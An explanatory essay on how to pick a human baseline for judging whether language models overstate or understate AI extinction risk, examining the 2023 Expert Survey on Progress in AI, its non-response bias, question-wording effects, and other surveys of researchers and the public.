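# Choosing a baseline for judging whether language models overstate or understate AI risk

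## What it means to overstate or understate AI risk

People often ask language models how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or to leave humanity alive but permanently and severely disempowered. Researchers often group the two as extinction-level outcomes. Kauk (2026) put the question to 241 models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, and the median answer was 10%.

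Whether that is too high depends on whose answers it is compared with. Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked the same question in 2023 of machine-learning researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals, and at least half answered 5% or less (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60% to a similar question at a Harvard book talk in March 2026.

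### Accuracy, representativeness and fair reporting

A model overstates a risk when its answer is higher than some baseline. The natural baseline is the true chance, and closeness to it is accuracy. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people to judge how often various causes of death occur, then compared their judgments with the actual frequencies. People tended to overestimate the small frequencies and underestimate the larger ones. "Overestimate" has a plain meaning there because the researchers had death counts to compare the judgments against.

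A different standard is representativeness, or how closely a model's answers match what some group of people believes. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls. For each question, they compared the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution of the public's. They numbered the options in order and calculated W, the smallest average number of steps answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. The score for a question with N options is 1 − W/(N − 1), and a model's overall score is the average across questions. If a question has four options from "a great deal" to "not at all" and every person picks "a great deal", a model that always picks the next option down is one step off out of a possible three and scores about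 0.67, while a model that always picks "not at all" scores 0.

Such a score is always relative to a group. Santurkar and colleagues point out that no model can score 1 for both Democrats and Republicans on abortion, and that closely matching some groups' views would be undesirable anyway. The score also depends on the whole spread of opinion, not just its centre. One OpenAI model in their study gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which reproduced the dominant view of certain groups but left out everyone in them who disagreed. A model that always puts the chance of extinction at 10% could fail in the same way, because its answer might be near the middle of a divided profession's estimates without showing that the profession is divided.

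Fair reporting, finally, means correctly stating who believes what. A model can meet this standard without giving an estimate of its own, by stating what researchers and forecasters answered in a given year and how far apart they were. Anyone can check such an account against the published surveys, but it can still mislead by omission, for instance by citing only the group with the lowest figures. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), which tests how models discuss their makers' controversies, measures whether models are forthcoming as well as impartial. AI companies describe their models as truth-seeking and objective, and they have a commercial stake in how those models describe the dangers of AI.

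A model that answers only "10%" may do well on one standard and badly on another. The figure might be accurate, but it is twice the researchers' median answer and doesn't report anyone's opinion. Kauk raises the last problem when he warns that models may convey a consensus on AI risk that humans do not have.

### Why nobody can check accuracy directly

Part of the difficulty is that "the true chance" can mean different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* distinguishes three main concepts. A probability can be a feature of the world, like the chance that a radium atom decays within 10,000 years, but nobody knows how to measure such a chance for human extinction from AI. It can be the degree to which the available evidence supports a claim, which people can argue about but have no agreed way to calculate. Or it can be a person's degree of confidence,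 in which case the number describes the person, and there may be no further fact that would make it too high or too low.

On any of these readings, the rules of probability can reveal some errors. A model that gives a 5% chance of an extinction-level outcome within a century and a 3% chance of the same outcome at any time has made a mistake, because the longer period includes the shorter one. The rules do not show which figure is wrong.

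Ordinary forecasts mostly avoid this problem because their outcomes become known and forecasters make many of them. One common scoring method, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, and over hundreds of days the forecaster who knows the chances and states them honestly should have the lowest average score.

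Scoring forecasts against outcomes does not work for extinction. If extinction happens, nobody is left to compute the score. If it does not happen, a forecast of probability p receives a penalty of p², so the best possible forecast is zero. Even if the true chance had been one in ten, a person who said 10% would score worse than a person who said 0% in every future where someone could compute the scores. Disempowerment short of extinction would leave people alive, though perhaps unable to score forecasts. The question that Kauk used also has no deadline, so nobody could ever declare that the outcome had not occurred.

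Past events are not much help either. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that AI catastrophe has no usable reference class. By contrast, astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to the frequency of large ones, because the system is purely physical. Nothing comparable connects, for example, the industrial revolution to the chance of losing control over a superintelligent machine. The historical record also has a gap, because a catastrophe that killed all observers would leave no one to find evidence of it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, concluded that people systematically underestimate the frequency of such catastrophes. Thomas, in *Dispelling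 the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that the gap exists but disputes the large claims others have based on it.

One could judge the forecasters instead of the forecast, and trust whoever did best on questions that have resolved. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) made this possible to try, because the same people forecast both short-range events and extinction. After 38 of its questions had resolved, short-range accuracy showed almost no correlation with views on long-run risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* So for now the track records favour neither the worried nor the unworried forecasters.

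Longer records might not show whether a forecaster overstates small risks. AI as Normal Technology compares a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except for never giving a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to tell them apart reliably by Brier score. If they forecast the same events, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough, but that is still far more than any forecaster is likely to make. Either way, someone who inflates a one-in-a-million risk to one in a hundred can have an excellent record.

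Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed a way to score forecasts without waiting decades for the outcome. Organisers randomly assign highly accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the median of another team's judgments, so feedback arrives in days. But Karger and his colleagues concede that this yields only "intersubjective truth". A good score shows that a judgment is representative of what capable forecasters think, with the hope that those forecasters are near the truth.

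It is still meaningful to call estimates of AI risk inaccurate. AI as Normal Technology gives reasons to suspect that published estimates are too high, including that belief in AI's power to change the world draws people into AI research. We can reasonably suspect bias from how a group formed, even without knowing the right answer. But unlike the 1978 study, this argument has no measurement behind it, and it doesn't show how large the bias is. A critic could also argue the opposite, that people whose careers depend on AI are inclined to understate its risk.

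### Five choices that make a baseline

We can measure how far a model's answer is from a baseline, which is a set of human answers to a stated question on a stated date. Whether the model's answer counts as "too high" or "too low" then depends on five choices: the population, the exact question, the date, the summary statistic, and how large a gap counts as an error.

The most visible choice is which population to use as the baseline. An answer of 10% is double the researchers' middle answer and at most a quarter of the Harvard audience's. Few people would propose the Harvard audience as a standard, since its members had chosen to attend a book talk. But rejecting it is a judgment about who deserves to be the standard, because the same calculation can be done for any group.

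The wording of the question matters for two reasons. Some changes in wording alter what the question is about. Extinction by 2100 is a narrower event than "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at any time, so a person can consistently give it a lower probability. Other changes alter only the phrasing, and if answers still shift, that is a framing effect. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by a given year, and others for the year by which that chance would reach a given level. Both versions were meant to measure the same belief, but one produced a date twice as far away as the other. A fair comparison therefore gives the model the same wording the humans saw, as Kauk did.

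The researchers in Kauk's comparison answered in the autumn of 2023, and the models answered in November 2026. Opinion can shift in far less time than that. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer. If researchers today would put the risk at 10%, a model that gives the same figure doesn't overstate the risk relative to them, even if its answer differs from the 2023 survey.

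The choice of summary statistic can determine whether a model counts as overstating or understating risk. Suppose eleven researchers give these probabilities, in percent: 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 15, 25, 40 and 67. A model that answers 10% overstates the risk relative to their median of 4% but understates it relative to their mean of 15%.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, here 4%. Compared with the median, the model's answer of 10% overstates the risk by a factor of two and a half. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, here 165 divided by 11, or 15%. Compared with the mean, the model's answer understates the risk by a third, even though the people, the question, the date and the model are the same.

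The mean is higher than the median because a few high answers pull it up without moving the median. If the most worried researcher's answer went from 67% to 100%, the mean would rise by three points and the median would stay at 4%. Real answers on this subject are skewed in the same way. The median better describes a typical member of the group, while the mean also reflects how worried the minority is.

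A percentile range describes the spread of the answers. About a tenth of the answers are at or below the 10th percentile, and about nine tenths are at or below the 90th. Among the eleven researchers, the 10th percentile is 0% and the 90th is 40%. The model's answer of 10% is well inside that range, so someone who counts only answers outside the range as errors would not count it as one.

Judging whether a model overstates or understates risk also requires choosing how large a gap from the baseline counts. The gap can be measured as a difference or a ratio, and these can give different impressions. If the baseline is 0.4%, an answer of 2% is less than two percentage points too high but five times the baseline. Ratios seem more informative for rare catastrophes, since a difference of two points sounds negligible whether the baseline is 0.4% or 40%. The threshold should also exceed the noise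 in the model's own answers. Kauk asked each model the question five times at each setting. Only a little more than half of the variation among single answers reflected stable differences between models and settings, so a screenshot of one conversation is weak evidence that a model leans either way. Averaging the five runs raised that share to 85%.

### Which risk, and whose opinion

"AI risk" also covers harms nearer than extinction, such as false information, fraud and biased decisions about people. Even within one group, opinion about these harms can differ from opinion about extinction. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% of researchers said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while the median probability given for extinction-level outcomes was 5%. The first figure measures concern and the second measures probability,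 and it is unclear from the survey whether people worried about false information because they thought it likely or disastrous.

So a model can overstate one AI risk while understating another. If it puts the chance of extinction-level outcomes at 20% and calls deepfakes a minor nuisance, it overstates extinction risk and understates misinformation risk compared with these researchers' views. A single score for its attitude to "AI risk" could average out the two errors and make the model look balanced.

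Four groups could reasonably supply the baseline. Machine-learning researchers know the technology and how fast it has improved, although Grace and colleagues note that they are experts in AI research, not forecasting. Superforecasters, who are chosen for their record of accurate forecasts, have shown a skill that the other groups mostly have not, but their record is on short-range and mostly geopolitical questions, and the skill may not carry over to forecasting an AI catastrophe. Safety researchers, who work on reducing severe risks from AI, have studied the question most closely, but many of them entered the field because they already thought the danger was large. The public has no special knowledge, but it has a democratic claim because it would bear both the catastrophe and the burden of preventing it, and governments owe it a justification for what they do about either.

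## Surveys of machine-learning researchers

The 5% median for machine-learning researchers comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round was the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. Both Kauk and the Harvard study took their question from it.

### How the 2023 survey worked

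The organisers, led by Katja Grace, selected people by publication record rather than by their own judgment of who was an expert. They wrote to everyone they could find contact details for who had published in the previous year at any of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, about 20,000 people in total. In 2022 they had used only NeurIPS and ICML.

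The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey's methods, that this was meant to limit non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from people who don't. Mentioning human extinction would give worried researchers an extra reason to accept, and might put off those who find the idea silly. The organisers also announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and offered $50 for a quarter of an hour's work, which should attract people who have no strong feelings about the subject.

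Each respondent followed a random path through the survey, and most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents. Because of this randomization, the people who answered a given question should resemble the respondents as a whole. Nearly everyone answered two questions that mentioned extinction, though some critics have misread the smaller numbers as a sign that most people skipped the extinction questions. One of the two was about how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI would be, with human extinction as an example of an extremely bad effect. The other, near the end of the survey, was directly about extinction-level outcomes and came in three versions. About half of the respondents got the general version, which has no deadline and names no particular cause beyond "future AI advances".

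The survey was open from 5 to 24 October 2023, and 2,778 people took part, about 15% of those contacted. That rate is low for surveys in general but not for surveys this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and suggested a rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. O'Donovan and colleagues, who recruited AI researchers in a similar way for a larger survey in 2025, got a 4% response rate.

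### What the researchers answered

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports 1,321 answers to the general question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Grace and colleagues report that 47% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

The median of 5% looks rather sensitive to small changes in the answers, because 47% of respondents answered 10% or higher. At least half answered 5% or lower, so at most 3% chose anything in between. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and the median here fell next to the jump from 5% to 10%. If about 40 of the 1,321 researchers had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have been 10%. This is roughly what happened with the version about human inability to control AI, where 51% answered 10% or more and the median was 10%. It is therefore accurate to say either that half of the researchers answered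 5% or less or that nearly half answered 10% or more, and a model that answers 10% is closer to the centre of this group than the phrase "double the median" suggests.

For the question about long-run effects, respondents were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Among 2,704 respondents, the median for extremely bad outcomes was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%, and 38% of respondents gave 10% or more. "Extremely bad" could include disasters short of an extinction-level outcome, but Grace and colleagues think most respondents probably had something like extinction or disempowerment in mind,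 because the answers were close to those on the direct questions.

In the same question, almost two thirds of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so they don't divide neatly into optimists and pessimists. Although 68% considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among respondents who considered bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

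"Most AI researchers expect AI to turn out well" is a fair summary of the 68%, and so is "Most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome" of the 58% who did. A model that gave only one of these summaries would mislead readers about what the field thinks. Answers to other questions were similarly mixed. Of the 671 respondents asked about other people's concerns, 55% said that worries about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 70% of those asked about AI safety research wanted society to give it more priority than it did.

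### The trend from 2016 to 2023

The median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts kept the questions nearly the same in each round, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so opinion in the field may hardly have changed while language models became famous.

The mean probability given to catastrophe did fall between 2022 and 2023, from 14% to 9%, as did the share of respondents who gave it at least 10%, from 48% to 38%. The 2023 respondents thus gave less weight to catastrophe by both measures, even though they expected machines to outperform humans at every task 13 years sooner than the 2022 respondents did. The median probability given to extremely good outcomes had fallen earlier, from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022.

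The fall in the mean may partly reflect a difference in who finished the survey. Grace and colleagues checked whether the four new venues could explain changes between the rounds, and found that respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full 2023 sample. But 95% of respondents completed the survey in 2023, compared with 73% in 2022, and only 559 of the 738 people who took part in 2022 appear in the results for this question. If the people who gave up in 2022 were less worried than those who stayed, part of the apparent drop is an artefact, but there doesn't seem to be any way to tell from the published figures.

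### Did worried researchers answer more often?

The survey had a 15% response rate, and the obvious objection is that the researchers who answered were the ones worried about AI. AI Impacts responds to this objection in several steps.

One possible source of bias is that people began the survey but left when they reached the questions about extinction. Very few did. Even if the 5% who dropped out were the least worried, and the next least worried 5% skipped the second extinction question, the median answer to both questions would still be 5%, because the answers now at the 47.5th percentile for the first question and the 45th for the second are also 5%.

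A larger number looked at some questions and left without answering any. Grace estimates that they made up around 15% of everyone who looked, or roughly 500 people. They could see at most three pages before the survey required an answer, and only the third page mentioned extinction. Even if all 500 left because they disliked the subject, their absence could have raised the median only if nearly all of them would have put the probability of extremely bad outcomes below 5%.

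That leaves people who never opened the survey. Safety researchers probably responded at a higher rate than others, as Grace concedes, and a few wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. But there are not many of them. Asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3% of respondents chose the top answer, "a particular interest". This is a generous upper limit on the share of safety researchers among respondents, since a person can take a particular interest in the subject without working on it or being alarmed by it.

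Grace's best evidence in the reply comes from respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median for extinction-level outcomes was also 5%. These respondents are unlikely to have joined the survey out of fear of AI, so the 5% median probably isn't the result of worried researchers being more likely to respond.

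This answers one version of the charge quite well, but not a weaker version. Respondents who had thought little about the subject still chose to take a survey on the future of AI, and nobody knows what similar people who ignored the email would have said. Grace argues that "massive bias" is unlikely, but a smaller bias could still shift the median. In the question about long-run effects, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes. If the figure among the 85% who didn't respond had been ten points lower, at 48%, which would not be surprising, the figure for all invited researchers would have been 0.15 × 58 + 0.85 × 48, or 49.5%, and the median would have dropped below 5%.

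Non-response could also have made the reported median too low, and an even smaller gap between respondents and non-respondents would be enough. On the general question, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more. If 51% of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for the whole group would have been 10%. Bringing the median for extremely bad outcomes down to zero would take a gap of at least 16 points. So modest non-response bias could plausibly put the field's true median a little below 5% or as high as 10%, but the bias would have to be much larger for the typical researcher to see no risk.

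Some sceptics chose not to take part, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined after reading the questions. He complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts.

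His objection to the assumption is reasonable for the question about long-run effects. A researcher who thinks such machines will probably never exist cannot say so in answering it, and a 5% chance of disaster if they exist implies a smaller chance overall. The objection is weaker for the general question, which does not assume that they will exist and still had the same median answer and a higher mean.

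Dietterich's refusal is a different sort of evidence, because non-response like his would make researchers look more worried than they are. Grace mentions a "tiny informal poll" which suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents had declined because of their opinions, though she doubts that it was so many. Even if it was, and all of them would have given extremely bad outcomes less than 5%, about 53% of the invited researchers would still have given 5% or more, assuming that everyone else resembled the respondents. The median would therefore not change. Refusals like Dietterich's could lower it only if they were considerably more common than that, or if the researchers who ignored the email also tended to share his view.

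AI Impacts also compared respondents with non-respondents on characteristics it could look up. Women responded at about two thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of the population. Researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond and gave higher medians for extinction-level outcomes, so their lower response rate made the results understate the field's concern. These comparisons are useful, but they can correct only for differences of opinion that correlate with gender or geography. A short follow-up survey of a random sample of non-respondents, paid enough that most accept, would test more directly whether their opinions differ from those of respondents.

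The defence is also stronger for the median than for the mean. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. If such people are over-represented, the mean is too high even if the median doesn't change. The effect is probably not huge. If the interested tenth of respondents had averaged 50% on the general question and were twice as common among respondents as in the field, the field's mean would be about 14% instead of 16%.

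### Other surveys of the field

Other teams' surveys of similar researchers provide another check on the ESPAI. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Of the 2,652 people they invited, 524 (about 20%) took part. The outcome labels at both ends of the scale were the same as in the ESPAI, but the median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 2%.

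| Year of survey | Survey | Median, extremely bad outcomes | Median, extremely good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | ESPAI | 5% | 20% |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 2% | 20% |
| 2022 | ESPAI | 5% | 10% |
| 2023 | ESPAI | 5% | 10% |

The reason for the 2% median is unclear. That survey had a better response rate, which could make its result more accurate, but the 2016 ESPAI also had a somewhat higher response rate than the 2023 round, and its median was 5%. Opinion may have dipped, or the two surveys may have reached slightly different people. Because answers cluster on a few round numbers, a small difference in the sample could produce a fairly large difference in the median. Either way, the medians are not quite as steady as the three ESPAI results of 5% suggest. A model that answered 2% would have matched the median of one survey of this profession and been at less than half the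 median of the other three.

In 2022, Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers who publish at computational linguistics conferences, the part of the field closest to language models. They asked whether it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI systems could this century lead to a disaster "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of the 327 respondents, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed.

This question measures something different from the ESPAI, though people sometimes set the two side by side as evidence either that many researchers are worried or that most are not. A nuclear war could kill billions without ending humanity or permanently disempowering it, so the question sets a lower bar than an extinction-level outcome. But it covers only this century and only catastrophes caused by the decisions of AI systems, which may leave out people who use AI as a weapon. The main difficulty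 is the word "plausible". A researcher who puts the chance at 3% might agree because that is worth taking seriously, or disagree because it is unlikely, so the 36% who agreed can't be converted into a median probability. Only about 5% of the 6,323 people in the target population took part.

The polling firm Generation Lab got more optimistic results when it surveyed 216 computer science professors in 2023. Asked where "we will land with AI in the end", 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic and 17% were somewhat or extremely pessimistic. This is compatible with the ESPAI, in which most respondents also leaned towards good outcomes. But the ESPAI also found many researchers who expect things to go well and still see a 5% chance of disaster, and asking only whether people are optimistic doesn't identify them.

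### How old the 2023 answers are

A model released in late 2026 is being compared with survey answers from 2023. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. When a forum user asked for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which appeared that October, covers only the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

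In a 2023 survey reported by Grace and colleagues, respondents also expected it to take 19 years before AI had an even chance of being able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July 2026 by more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, says that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. The survey baseline therefore reflects expectations of much slower progress than these companies now describe.

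Researchers today may well be more worried, but the 2023 answers can't establish that. The change between 2022 and 2023 is a reason not to infer opinions about danger from opinions about the speed of AI progress. A survey of authors from 2026 would also reach many people who were not yet publishing when AI Impacts sent its invitations, since the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years.

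Some newer indications of researchers' views are available, but none replaces the 2023 ESPAI. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The closest ESPAI question asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. A slower rate was chosen by 35%, the current rate by 27% and a faster rate by 39%.

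A move from 35% to more than half would be a big change of opinion only if the two surveys had asked comparable people a comparable question. A headline share can't serve as a baseline without the sample, the response rate and the exact wording, and even with them it would measure a policy preference rather than a probability. One researcher could favour a slowdown because of a 2% risk of disaster, or because of unemployment and fraud, while another could expect disaster and still think a slowdown impossible. According to the ESPAI's numbers, unease had also spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners by 2023 at the latest, though Sandle presents this as a recent change.

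*Pacing the Frontier* points in the same direction. Its 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI research. But a petition includes only people who chose to sign, so we can't infer from it what the typical employee believes, let alone the typical conference author.

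Without a better baseline, the 2023 median can still support a dated claim, such as "this model's answer is twice the median that machine-learning researchers gave in October 2023", but not the claim that a model's estimate is higher than researchers' estimates are now. The 2023 median was already close to 10%, so a small shift in opinion since then would be enough to close the gap.

### What these respondents are expert in

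Publishing a paper at NeurIPS shows that a person can do research that other specialists respect. People who have done so usually know some part of the technology well and have some sense of how quickly it has improved, which helps them judge whether a particular method will work. But an estimate of extinction risk also depends on how companies compete, how governments respond, and whether people would notice a dangerous system in time to stop it. There is no special reason to expect a computer vision researcher to be good at judging any of these.

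The answers show little evidence of shared expertise on the question. If experience in AI research taught people how dangerous AI is, senior and junior researchers should give different answers, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect. The respondents also disagreed so widely that most of them must be far from the truth, whatever it is. Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, but averaging works best when the errors are independent and cancel out. Researchers who read the same papers and follow the same arguments may well share their errors.

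Grace claims less for the survey than others often do. It shows that some people who work in AI take extinction seriously. People used to deny this, and if they had been right, everyone else would have had a good reason to relax. Policy also has to rest on some guess about the future, and she prefers the guesses of thousands of informed people to the unstated guesses of whoever is making the decision. But she treats the numbers as rough estimates that call for more careful study. Because the respondents are not expert forecasters, she and her colleagues warn in the paper that the respondents' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth".

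## How the wording of a question changes the answer

That warning exists partly because the researchers' answers changed a great deal with the wording of the questions. Grace and colleagues could measure this because they gave random subsets of respondents different versions of many questions. When the answers to two versions differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is probably responsible.

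Some changes in wording moved the answer by decades, but not all of them mattered. When the organisers asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, half of the 2023 respondents saw an extra example about bias in AI systems, and it had no effect on the results.

### Different dates for the same milestone

Some respondents estimated when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others estimated when they would do so in every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

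Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do everything a surgeon does can do a surgeon's job. The forecast date for automating all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks. But the respondents put it 69 years later, and gaps of more than 60 years also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 rounds.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, and the two questions did differ in other ways. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking of the hardest case first probably leads people to give a later overall date. It might also make their answer more accurate, since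 someone who has just pictured a difficult job may notice obstacles that are easy to miss when thinking about "every task". We therefore can't tell from the gap which date is closer to the truth.

Whether a model's forecast looks early or late depends on which survey question it is compared with. If a model predicts that machines will surpass people at everything by 2080, its forecast is 33 years later than the researchers' when the question is about tasks, and 36 years earlier when it is about occupations.

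The organisers also varied whether they asked for years or probabilities. In the "fixed-probabilities" version, respondents received the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and gave the number of years until the event became that likely to have happened. In the "fixed-years" version, they received dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the probability that the event would happen by each date. Someone who sees an even chance within 20 years should answer "20 years" in the first version and "50%" in the second, because both answers express the same forecast.

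The wording changed respondents' forecasts of when machines will outperform humans at every task. The fixed-probabilities group, who were asked how many years it would take to reach given probabilities, gave a 50% chance within 17 years, or by roughly 2040. The fixed-years group, who were asked how likely it was within given numbers of years, gave a 50% chance within 34 years, or by roughly 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups. To compare a model with that date properly, a tester would have to ask the model both ways, fit a smooth curve to each set of three answers, and average the curves, as Grace and colleagues did.

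Some comparisons are useful despite framing effects. In 2022, the combined forecast put the same milestone 37 years away. Even the more cautious of the two 2023 groups gave a shorter time, so the researchers' expectations had changed by more than the wording could explain.

### Versions of the extinction question

The three versions of the question about extinction-level outcomes differed by only a few words. The general version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing" such an outcome. The loss-of-control version replaced that phrase with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing". The 100-year version added "within the next 100 years" to the general wording. The last row of the table is for the question about long-run effects.

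| What respondents gave a probability for | Number of answers | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction-level outcome from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction-level outcome from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction-level outcome from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

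The loss-of-control version should have had the lower median of the first two. Losing control of advanced AI is only one way that AI advances could cause human extinction. They could also, for example, help someone build a biological weapon. A consistent person therefore cannot give extinction from loss of control a higher probability than extinction from AI advances in general. If every researcher were consistent, the median for the narrower question could be higher only because of differences between the random samples.

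Nobody answered both versions, so no individual researcher contradicted himself, but one person could not consistently hold the group's combined answers. The medians make this contradiction look larger than it is. The shares answering 10% or more differ by only four points, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten with samples of this size. But chance is not a very satisfying explanation, because the medians in 2022 were also 10% for the loss-of-control version and 5% for the general version.

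A more likely explanation is that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. Psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more probable than a broader claim that includes it, an error called the conjunction fallacy.

AI Impacts defends its headline figure by comparing the versions of the question. If researchers put at least 5% on such an outcome within 100 years, they should put at least 5% on it happening at any time, so every version supports a general risk of 5% or more. This is correct, but the same reasoning applied to the loss-of-control version would put the general risk at 10% or more. A critic who judges a model against the general median of 5% has to choose the researchers' answer to one question over what their answer to another implies.

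As one would expect, fewer respondents gave 10% or more when the question covered only the next century, and the six-point difference from the general version is harder to attribute to chance. So the researchers did pay attention to what they were estimating, although this didn't show in the median.

The format of the long-run question also seems to have lowered respondents' estimates. The mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9%, compared with 16.2% on the general version. The long-run question assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist and allows for lesser disasters, both of which should have raised the figure. But respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so giving more to disaster meant giving less to something else, whereas the general version asked about disaster alone. This may be the most important framing effect for anyone who uses means, since it nearly halves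 the figure.

Press coverage can also change the wording after a survey is over. Scientific American describes January 2024 headlines reporting that researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The survey's direct questions had combined extinction with similarly severe disempowerment, and nobody knows how respondents would have split the two. Grace suspects that literal extinction may be a small part of what they had in mind, partly because some mentioned other outcomes in their written comments. A model that gives 2% for extinction alone could therefore agree completely with researchers who gave 5% for the combined outcome.

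### Percentages and "1 in X"

The most extreme wording effect comes from a survey of the public. Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These questions were only about extinction, not disempowerment.

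In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities. For example, a fair coin lands tails 1 time in 2, lightning kills about 1 person in 300,000, and a random newborn has about a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming US president. Respondents then estimated the chance of extinction by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The estimate for any cause had previously been 5%, or 1 in 20, so it fell by a factor of 750,000. The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000.

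The two estimates are too far apart for one to be a refinement of the other. A 1 in 20 chance of extinction should alarm anyone who believes it, while a 1 in 15 million chance can safely be ignored. Many of the participants probably thought something like "possible but very unlikely" and had no number in mind until the question suggested a scale. People asked for a percentage tend to give a whole number between 0 and 100, while people shown the odds of being struck by lightning or of a newborn becoming president tend to give odds of one in millions. The median for extinction was close to the figure given for the newborn.

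The experiment changed the examples and the answer format together, so it can't show which mattered more. A follow-up could easily separate them by giving some people the examples as percentages and others the "1 in X" format with only common events, such as rolling a six. Repeating the test on researchers would also be useful. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents might show a similar effect, though they suggest that technical training would make it smaller.

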